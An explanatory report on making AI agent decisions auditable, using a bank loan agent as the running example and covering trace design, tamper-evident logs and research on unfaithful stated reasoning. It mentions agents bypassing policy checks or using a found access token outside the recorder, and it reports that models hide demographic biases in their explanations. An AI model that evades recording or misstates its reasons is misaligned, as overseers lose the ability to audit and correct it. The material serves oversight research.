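Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to oversee agents while they run, because no test before launch can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. People can also get information the agent doesn't have. For example, a loan officer can phone Reed and learn that she has just returned from unpaid leave. Human review does sometimes work. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine is mostly critical of human oversight, but it cites UK child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

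The opposing argument is that people start approving requests without checking them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a coding agent that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second agent has more oversight but a worse result, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is approving out of habit and lets a malicious action through. Mitchell and colleagues share this concern and add that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to check it. They want companies to design with the reviewer in mind, for example by rotating staff and adding deliberate pauses. Anthropic instead made its automated check the default for many users, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

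The case for human review is strongest when a reviewer has few cases, enough time and a way to find out more, and weakest for long runs of routine approvals. The bank should therefore escalate sparingly, even where the law requires some human oversight. It should also plant applications with known errors in the officers' queue and count how many the officers catch. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would correct only about 20 of the 150 errors in the 300 applications from the earlier example, raising accuracy from 80% to 82%.

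## What must a record of an agent's decisions contain?

The loan officer who reviews Dana Reed's application has to rely on what the bank's software recorded about it. So does anyone who investigates a complaint from Reed a year later, when the bank may have replaced the model and rewritten its policy. The record must contain enough information for that person to repeat the policy's calculations without asking the agent.

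### One loan decision, span by span

The table shows a trace of Reed's case in which the income-check tool fails once and a loan officer makes the final decision. It omits the short model calls between tool calls.

| Span | Contents in Reed's case |
|---|---|
| Request | Application number and time; stated income of $4,000; new loan at $400 a month; versions of the agent and the lending policy |
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, instructions, and the output, a proposed credit-file lookup |
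| Credit-file call | Argument: application number. Result: repayments of $880 a month, no missed payments |
| Income check, first attempt | Argument: application number. Result: timed out after 10 seconds |
| Income check, second attempt | Same argument. Result: average pay deposits of $3,100 a month |
| Model call | Proposed decision, "refer", with a note for the officer |
| Rule check | Gap of $900, or 22.5% of stated income, against a limit of 20%; referral allowed |
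| Agent's action | Status changed from "new" to "referred" |
| Human decision | Officer's identity, what the officer saw, the time, and the decision to advance Reed because she had just returned from unpaid leave |
| Final action | Status changed from "referred" to "advanced" |

The trace identifies both the model requested and the model that answered, because a developer can point a general model name at a new version. It also keeps the failed income check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier draft. If the record omits the blocked draft, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent fixed the problem or bypassed the check.

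The record needs separate entries for the agent's proposal and the rule check. Suppose the agent had proposed to advance Reed and the bank's rule had changed this to a referral. If the log contained only final statuses, the referral would look like the agent's own correct decision, and the bank would overestimate the agent's accuracy.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes the same separation, using eight fields for each action. The fields record what the model proposed, which rules checked it, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, what information the agent had read, which software versions were in use, and which other agent, if any, had delegated the task. The design leaves out the model's reasoning text because its form varies between developers, it raises privacy concerns, and contracts may forbid logging it.

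Named fields also make a trace easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for the one rule check that mattered. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, while a search on the right field returned only the correct one. A skilled investigator would probably do better than this simple text search, but would still have to guess the wording of each program's messages.

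### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Monitoring tools from different companies can exchange traces through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called `invoke_agent` for one run of an agent, with fields for the agent's version and both model names. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual structure, in which the `invoke_agent` span contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

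These conventions leave out most of the content unless the developer asks for it. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool's name is a recommended field, but its arguments and results are "opt-in", as are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. With the default settings, Reed's trace would show two income-check calls and an error on the first, but not the $3,100.

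OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to customer data and to operational data. A developer who wants the content can put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in each span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive or very large data, so the bank should probably use it.

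The bank would also have to design its own spans for rule checks and human approvals. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations covered model calls, tool calls, document retrieval and running an agent, but not these two.

The conventions are still changing. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) noted that they were in "Development" status with no public timeline for a stable version. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the repository still had the "Development" label and no official release.

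This matters for records that must last for years, because field names can change. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools not to switch to new names by default, so two tools in the same bank could use different names for the same field. The bank should store the version of the conventions with each trace and copy the fields its policy depends on into a format it controls.

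### Where the trail breaks between companies

Agents often reach other companies' tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe) compares it to a USB-C port for AI applications. Suppose an outside data company runs the bank's income check by reading Reed's pay deposits from her account at another bank. The bank's trace contains its request and the answer, $3,100. Only the data company knows which accounts it read and whether it used an out-of-date copy of the records.

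If Reed disputes the figure, the lender needs the data company's records. MCP has no built-in standard for keeping such records or handing them over. Duraphe says the protocol's July 2026 release gives companies central control over which agents can use which systems, but argues that the lack of tracing and logging standards leaves a gap in accountability. Access settings could show that the agent was allowed to check Reed's income, but not what happened during the check.

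The July release closed part of the gap by standardizing the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one system to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the lender and the data company both use these names, their spans can appear as a single trace. But each company still has to record its own spans and agree to share them.

Other changes in the release make that identifier more important. The project removed the protocol's session numbers, which every request in a session had to include, so the data company can no longer use them to group the lender's calls. It also began retiring MCP's own logging feature, which the Agentic AI Foundation expects to keep working for at least twelve months. The replacements are logs written to a program's error output or to OpenTelemetry. With either one, the data company chooses where its log goes, and the lender may not be able to see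 it.

*The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the protocol's maintainers listed audit trails as a gap in their 2026 plan but assigned them to extensions, not the core protocol. Extensions are optional, so the lender could support one that the data company does not. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) announced a newer plan that made agent identity a priority. That would help the data company tell whose agent had called it, but would not make it keep a record of the call.

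Leaving logging out of the core protocol is reasonable, because OpenTelemetry already exists and the lender can record its own side of every call. But the lender also needs a contract that requires the data company to store the trace identifier with each lookup and provide the matching records on request.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did.

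| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How the loan record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It lists the credit-file call but not the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, approvals and handovers | It omits the failed income check |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the policy | It omits the verified income |
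| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It identifies the agent but not the officer |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | An administrator can edit it unnoticed |

They define measures for each condition. For actions, they measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record separately from the share of necessary fields recorded for each action. If the bank needs the name, time, arguments and result of each tool call, but its log contains only the name and time of every call, the log covers 100% of the actions but only 50% of the fields. A company that reports only the first figure makes its log look much more complete than it is.

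Context is harder to measure because a missing entry can mean either that a step did not happen or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each stage. The bank's software could write "income check: not run" when the agent reaches a decision without checking income.

Responsibility often runs through several parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers of authority: the person making the request, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tool. The paper argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person and stay within what that person delegated. A valid key to the credit-file tool does not entitle the loan agent to look up someone who never applied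 for a loan. To detect such a lookup, the bank needs the application number in each tool span.

### Why one missing field can defeat an audit

The central result of *Auditable Agents* concerns policy checks. A rule π needs a certain set of fields. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry in the record L, then

π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means undecidable. The auditor can conclude neither that the agent complied nor that it broke the rule.

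Take the bank's 20% limit on income gaps. To check it, an auditor needs the stated income, the verified income and the decision. Suppose the agent wrongly advances Reed and correctly advances Lee Grant, whose application matches hers except for a verified income of $3,900. If the bank never recorded the verified income, the relevant entries for the two cases are identical:

- stated income: $4,000
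- monthly repayments with the new loan: $1,280
- income check: completed
- decision: advance

No other log would tell the auditor which of the two decisions broke the rule, even if the bank stored every word the model produced and every credit-file entry. Rerunning the income check a year later would not help much either, because it would average a different six months and would not show which figure the agent had received.

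Nian and colleagues also measure the share of rules that an auditor can check from a record. Suppose the bank has four rules: look up the credit file, run the income check, refer large income gaps, and decline applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of verified income. If the record omits the verified income, an auditor can check only the first two, so the share is 50%. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings would give no higher a share, since it omits tool results.

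The result follows from the meaning of "needs", as Nian and colleagues admit. It is also slightly too strict for individual cases. Suppose an applicant states an income of $4,000 and would have repayments of $2,000. If verified income is within 20% of the stated figure, it is at most $4,800, and repayments are at least 41.7% of it, so the agent should decline. If the gap is larger, the agent should refer. Advancing this applicant is therefore wrong at any verified income, and an auditor can establish that without knowing the verified income.

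Before launching an agent, a bank should list the fields needed to check each rule and confirm that the agent's traces contain all of them. This works only for rules that a program can check, not for a rule such as "treat applicants respectfully", which has no definite list of fields.

### Overhead, and what survives when logs are lost

To test whether full recording is practical, Nian and colleagues used Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs and writes a signed record of the result. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so an applicant would not notice the delay.

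Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 200,000 calls a year by the bank's agent would produce about 2,400 false alarms, a much bigger problem for the bank than the milliseconds of delay. The bank could avoid these alarms by using such a program to record calls and enforce only the bank's own exact rules.

Aegis produces a record while deciding whether to block an action, which weakens some people's argument that companies should concentrate on blocking harmful actions because a record only helps afterwards. An allowed action can also turn out to be wrong, as advancing Reed would, and the bank then needs to know how it happened.

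Nian and colleagues also tested what investigators can recover without logs. Their method slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern set by a secret key. Someone with the keys can then estimate from the finished text which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

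The method did much worse in a harder test that removed all agent identifiers. It scored 21.5% to 24.5%, while the alternatives scored 0% to 4.2%. If these scores are ordinary accuracy, guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, at 17% to 25%. The alternatives' near-zero scores suggest a stricter measure, but either way an investigator could not rely on the method's answer.

Even perfect attribution would not help with Reed's case, because it could show that the loan agent wrote the note to the officer but not what the income check returned. Nian and colleagues agree that recovery cannot replace logging or restore a field nobody recorded.

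They tested only tools they had built themselves and never carried out a complete audit of any one system. Their evidence that the problem is widespread is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which they treat as a sign that those projects could not support an audit either. But when they scanned another system with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms, so the 617 may also include many false alarms. The argument about missing fields does not depend on any of these figures.

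### Hash chains, signatures and outside anchoring

Suppose the agent wrongly advanced Reed, and a manager at the bank later wants the decision to look right. The manager would only need to change the verified income from $3,100 to $3,900. The bank can use hashes to detect such a change. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one.

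In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income check returned $3,100 | none | 7c2e |
| 2 | Agent decided to advance | 7c2e | b41d |
| 3 | Application advanced | b41d | 09fa |

If the manager changes entry 1 to $3,900, its hash becomes, say, 52d8. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c2e, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the manager has to put 52d8 in entry 2, which changes that entry's hash, and then update entry 3 as well. The last hash is no longer 09fa, but the chain is consistent again.

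A chain therefore protects the record only if someone has a trustworthy copy of a later hash. It also doesn't protect the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, and a plain chain revealed edits and deletions at all but the final entry.

A digital signature makes rewriting harder. The recording software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manager without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered entry. Signed records are the highest of the four integrity levels that Nian and colleagues define, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected records. But the bank controls the private key, so in a dispute between Reed and the bank, signatures alone do not rule out that the bank rewrote and re-signed everything.

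Outside anchoring addresses this by storing a hash where the bank cannot change it. If the bank sends 09fa to an independent party on the day of the decision, a rewritten log that ends in another hash will not match. To avoid sending one hash per entry, Bindschaedler and colleagues combine 100 entries into a Merkle tree, a structure with a single hash at the top. With about seven other hashes, an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to the batch without seeing the other 99.

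Anchoring also catches a bank that keeps two internally consistent logs and shows a different one to each investigator. In the tests, comparing the logs with the anchored hashes detected this every time, while hash chains and Merkle trees never did.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the outside party. Their full system added about 48 millionths of a second per entry. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If the loan agent handled 50,000 applications a year with ten entries each, anchoring the resulting 500,000 entries would cost about $11.50 on the low-fee network.

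At that volume, though, a batch of 100 would take about an hour and three-quarters to fill, and anyone who controlled the system could alter entries before the bank anchored them. Batches of ten would shorten that window to about ten minutes and cost about $115 a year. The bank probably doesn't need a blockchain, which is most useful when the parties cannot agree on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that chained logs on storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper where the parties agree to trust one.

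These methods show only that nobody changed the record after the bank anchored it. If the income-check tool counted Reed's savings transfers as pay and returned $3,900, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. Signing an old log likewise gives no assurance about changes made before the signature.

A chain also cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder. An agent that finds a spare access token, as the one at PocketOS did, might call an outside service by a route the recorder does not cover. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee completeness. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the bank was running unmodified recording software. Until then, the bank could compare its log with records that others keep. If the data company bills it for 50,200 income checks and the log contains 50,000, the bank should investigate the 200 missing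 entries.

### How much should the bank leave out?

A complete trace of Reed's case contains her income, her debts and her unpaid leave. A log of 50,000 such traces would be a valuable target for thieves, and the engineers who use it to fix software faults don't need to know anyone's salary. Data-protection laws such as Europe's GDPR also require companies to collect no more personal data than they need. These are good reasons to record less, and OpenTelemetry's default settings reflect them.

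Nian and colleagues reply that these are design problems, and list remedies such as selective recording, redaction and encryption. They concede they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. For the loan agent, selective recording would solve much of the problem, because the bank's rules require the average pay deposit of $3,100, not every transaction in Reed's account over six months.

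If the trace leaves out the transactions, an auditor who sees only the average cannot tell whether it included savings transfers. The bank could keep the bank statement in its ordinary customer files and put a reference to it and its hash in the trace. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Productionizing MCP for Regulated Industries*, a summary of a talk by Hariskumar Panakkal of the technology company Wipro, similarly recommends that banks keep personal data on a separate channel from the agent's tool traffic.

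Redaction works for details that no rule uses. The bank can replace Reed's name with an application number without affecting any check, but replacing her income with "[removed]" would make two of the four rules impossible to check.

The bank can keep the income but limit who can read it by encrypting it and storing the keys separately. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. The software calculates these keys from a batch key, and the batch key from one master secret. This saves storage, but a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

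It also complicates deletion. In principle, the bank can erase Reed's data by destroying the key and leaving the unreadable text in place, which keeps the hash chain intact. But Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone who has the batch key can recalculate the entry's key. The same is true of destroying the batch key while the master secret exists. The bank would do better to give each applicant an independent random key and destroy that one.

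The hash that remains can also leak information. If it was computed from the unencrypted text, someone who knows the rest of Reed's entry could try every whole-dollar income up to $20,000 a month and quickly find the one that produces the same hash. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the bank destroys the number along with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that whether this legally counts as deletion depends on the jurisdiction.

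Storage is a smaller problem for the bank. At 512 bytes each, 500,000 entries would need about 256 megabytes. Full model inputs and outputs are much larger, but even at 200 kilobytes per application they would total only 10 gigabytes a year. The bank can reduce this by storing the agent's instructions once and recording a version number in each trace. Storage costs are a more serious problem for a service with a hundred million conversations.

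Such services often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure speed or spot common errors. Sampling doesn't suit decisions about people, because a 10% sample would leave a 90% chance that Reed's trace was missing when she complained. Keeping only the traces that contain errors would not help, because a wrongful decline usually looks like a normal run. For every application, the bank should keep the fields its rules need.

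Legal duties and the time a loan takes to default determine how long the bank keeps the decision fields, but it could delete full model outputs after a few months unless a case is in dispute. Engineers could normally work with encrypted traces and request a key when a fault depends on an applicant's figures. The bank would record who asked and why.

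## Do an agent's recorded reasons explain its decisions?

An agent's recorded reasons do not reliably explain its decisions. Suppose the loan agent declines Lee Grant, who would advance under the bank's policy, and attaches the note "Existing debts are too high for this income." The trace records that the agent made both lookups, received repayments of $880 and a verified income of $3,900, and declined. The note is stated reasoning, meaning the explanation or step-by-step text that a model produces alongside a decision. The trace shows that the model wrote the note, but no entry records whether Grant's debts caused the decision, so the bank has to infer the cause.

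*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Grant's note could be both incomplete and unsound. Suppose Grant made several grammatical mistakes when describing the purpose of the loan. The agent could have written the same note even if those mistakes had influenced its decision and the debts had not.

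### Searching for factors the reasoning omits

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They call these "unverbalized biases", using "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. They tested seven models on choosing job applicants to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 applications) and admitting students (1,500 applications). The loan and student applications were synthetic.

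The search has five steps:

1. **Propose factors.** Software sorts the files into ten groups of similar cases. OpenAI's o3 model reads three files from each group and lists features that might sway a biased reader, such as sex or tone. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. **Write paired versions.** Another model rewrites each file twice, once to add or strengthen the factor and once to remove or reverse it. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors, mostly because the rewrites changed something else too.
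3. **Drop factors the model openly uses.** If the tested model cites a factor in more than 30% of its reasoning on the original files, the search drops it.
4. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides both versions of 200 files, then of more files, until the result is clear or the files run out.
5. **Check the reasoning.** Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a reason. The search drops any factor cited in more than 30% of these cases.

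The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs, approving only the formally worded version in 80 and only the casual version in 40. The effect of formal wording is (80 − 40)/1,000, or four percentage points. If tone made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.05% of the time. Because testing many factors produces false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. With 77 factors the threshold is about 0.065%, so the effect of tone would count as statistically significant.

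The table shows every kind of factor they found, with the direction of the effect.

| Task | Who or what the models favoured | Models | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
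| Loans | Women | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Good English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Women | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B | 2.6–6.0 |
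| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Across all the pairs of loan applications where ethnicity changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model's reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time. In one pair, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, on the grounds that his income was suspiciously high for a janitor. When the application described him as African American, the model approved him and treated the same income as a strength.

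A single pair like this proves little, because the models ran with some deliberate randomness and decided each version only once. The published figures for this factor imply that the decision changed in favour of the minority applicant in about 120 of 1,490 pairs and the other way in about 30. If random variation works equally in both directions, it could account for about 30 of the 120, so the evidence for the effect is the imbalance between the two counts.

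### How reliable is the search?

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply 20 biases, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. In ordinary use it probably misses more, since it can find only factors that o3 proposes.

Only 67% of the reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but the method used for the intervals treats the two versions of each file as unrelated samples. The test on pairs is more appropriate and gives stronger evidence. A more serious concern is that a rewrite may change more than the intended factor, despite the quality check.

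Of 152 possible factors in GPT-4.1's loan decisions, the search dropped 129 because the model cited them too often, and found no clear effect for another 21. The remaining two were both versions of a preference for women, so the results do not show that stated reasoning leaves out most of what matters. Disclosure also depends on the task. Good English had a much larger effect in a hiring test, 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. The bank therefore cannot assume that a model that disclosed a factor in one task will disclose it in another.

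### How often do models disclose a hint?

Other researchers plant a known influence and check whether the model discloses it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model's own earlier response. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

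The rate depends heavily on the method. Young's second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6%. An earlier study that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's test. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made models more likely to mention them. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary run-to-run variation, in which case there was no influence to disclose.

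In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts that models wrote before answering mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the bank stores only the loan agent's note to the officer, it may be discarding the more informative text. It should also store the reasoning text when the model's developer makes it available.

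*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments that it then uses to reach its answer. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but an auditor who reads that reasoning still won't learn about the hint.

Models also give reasons that their input contradicts. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidate answers, such as films, and then name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. The bank can catch this kind of error by comparing the agent's note with the figures in the trace.

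The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before release and reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Replaying a case with one input changed

A stronger way to find a cause is to change one input, run the case again many times, and see whether the decisions change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that does this for any step of a trajectory. It restores everything the agent had seen up to that step, replaces an action or a tool result, and lets the agent continue. The paper cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14% of the time, which is a good reason not to rely on an LLM judge reading the trace.

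To investigate Grant's case, the bank would use the same model version, instructions and stored tool results. Suppose it runs three versions of the application 50 times each:

| Version of Grant's application | Declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 of 50 |
| Grammar corrected | 5 of 50 |
| Existing repayments cut from $880 to $480 | 18 of 50 |

Correcting the grammar reduces the rate of declines from 40% to 10%. The margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 16 points, so the grammar almost certainly matters. Cutting the repayments reduces the rate by only four points, with a margin of error of 19. The debts were the reason given in the note, but the bank has no good evidence that they mattered. It also can't rule out a moderate effect. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 720 runs of each version.

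The bank can say that the grammar mistakes made a decline four times as likely. It can't say that Grant would certainly have advanced without them, because the agent would have declined some of the corrected applications too.

Replay can also show where a decision went wrong. The bank can have the agent redo each step without changing any input. Redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step that still changes the outcome when redone. If redoing the final model call never leads the agent to grant the application, but redoing an earlier summary of the application does, the bank should examine the summary. Shah has tested this method only on artificial examples with known causes.

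*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models give unreliable answers when asked what change would have reversed their decisions, so asking the agent would be a poor substitute for the bank's replays. The suggested changes that would work were often much larger than necessary, and when asked for the smallest change, models often suggested one that would not work.

### Where replay fails

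Random variation between runs can look like the effect of a change. If the agent declines Grant 40% of the time, a single rerun has a 60% chance of advancing Grant even when nothing has changed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, removes one document from a recorded search and attributes any later difference to that document. This attribution is sound only if a rerun with the document still in place would have repeated the original steps. The bank needs the 50 unchanged runs to measure the noise floor, which is how much results differ when the same case is run again.

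Editing the text can also affect the decision, regardless of the edit's content. Rastogi added the supposedly missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and compared the result with adding an irrelevant sentence. The fact changed the model's choice clearly more often than the irrelevant sentence did in only one of three sets of tests. In one set, the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. The bank should therefore add a fourth version of Grant's application, with harmless edits of about the same size as the grammar corrections.

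Some changes produce unrealistic applications. If the bank raises Grant's stated income to $6,000 but leaves verified income at $3,900, the agent should refer the case because of the 35% gap alone. Cutting the repayments without changing the rest of the credit file could create a subtler contradiction, and the agent might react to that instead of the lower debt. A name-swap test usually avoids this problem because it changes only the name, but few financial details can realistically change alone.

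Changing one input at a time can also miss causes that overlap. Suppose the agent declines applicants who write poorly and also those who are self-employed. If a self-employed applicant writes poorly, correcting only the grammar or changing only the employment status won't change the decision. The bank would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered unless it also changed both together.

The same overlap can make a true explanation useless to an applicant. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applied for public housing but had assets over the limit and already owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets but not the home, so a family that reduced its assets in response would be denied again. Arunkumar tested 20 models on denials like this. In 37% of cases where an explanation fully covered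 one true reason, acting on what it cited could not reverse the denial. Asking the models to list every rule that applied helped, which is useful to a bank that owes Grant reasons for its decision.

Old cases are harder to replay because the model and the tools' data may have changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the bank can only test how the new one treats Grant. A fresh credit-file lookup would also return Grant's current debts, so the replay would change both the model and the data.

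*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes replay that reuses both the model's recorded responses and the tools' results. This reproduces the original run, but the bank needs new model responses to test a change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the tool results can stay fixed unless the agent asks for something new. If the corrected application led the agent to request a second credit report, the bank would have no stored report to return. Dropping those runs could distort the comparison, so the bank should report them separately or test against a frozen copy of the credit database.

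### Why keep the stated reasoning?

Stated reasoning is still useful for debugging. Suppose the agent's reasoning on Grant's case had described $3,900 as a yearly income. An engineer could label the figure "monthly" and replay the case to confirm the cause. Without the reasoning, the engineer would have to guess which of many inputs to change first.

Recorded reasons also have some value for predicting what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help others predict how the models will answer related questions. In one serious failure from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. It reversed its answer when the person's race and marital status changed, though its explanation had mentioned neither.

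Researchers from several AI companies and AISI reached a similar view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They accept that monitoring a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods. The bank should therefore treat the reasoning as a source of leads. It should run the replay if the reasoning mentions Grant's grammar, but it can't rule out the grammar's influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

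The permanent record can still omit the reasoning, as in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, because an auditor can check the bank's four rules without it. Wherever the bank stores the reasoning, it should label the field "stated reasoning" rather than "reason for decision", so that nobody copies the model's explanation into a letter to Grant as fact.

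## How is bias in an agent's decisions measured?

Replaying Lee Grant's application can show that grammar mistakes affected one decision, but demographic bias is a pattern across many applicants. The bank can look for it by comparing the agent's real decisions on different groups, such as men and women. These decisions reflect everything that affects applicants, but the bank can't tell from a gap between groups alone what caused it. The bank can also run a name-swap test, which submits applications that are identical except for a name signalling sex or race. This test isolates one possible cause of bias but misses the others.

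### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the agent advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75.

The usual threshold is 0.80, known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from US hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to treating this rule of thumb as the legal test for discrimination. The guidelines also allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Their standing has weakened because OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed references to them in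 2026 after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion. The bank can still use the ratio to decide where to investigate.

The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) therefore counts adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.80 and the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, here 52.5%, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is 2.1 standard errors. With 40 in each group, it is only 1.3, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time.

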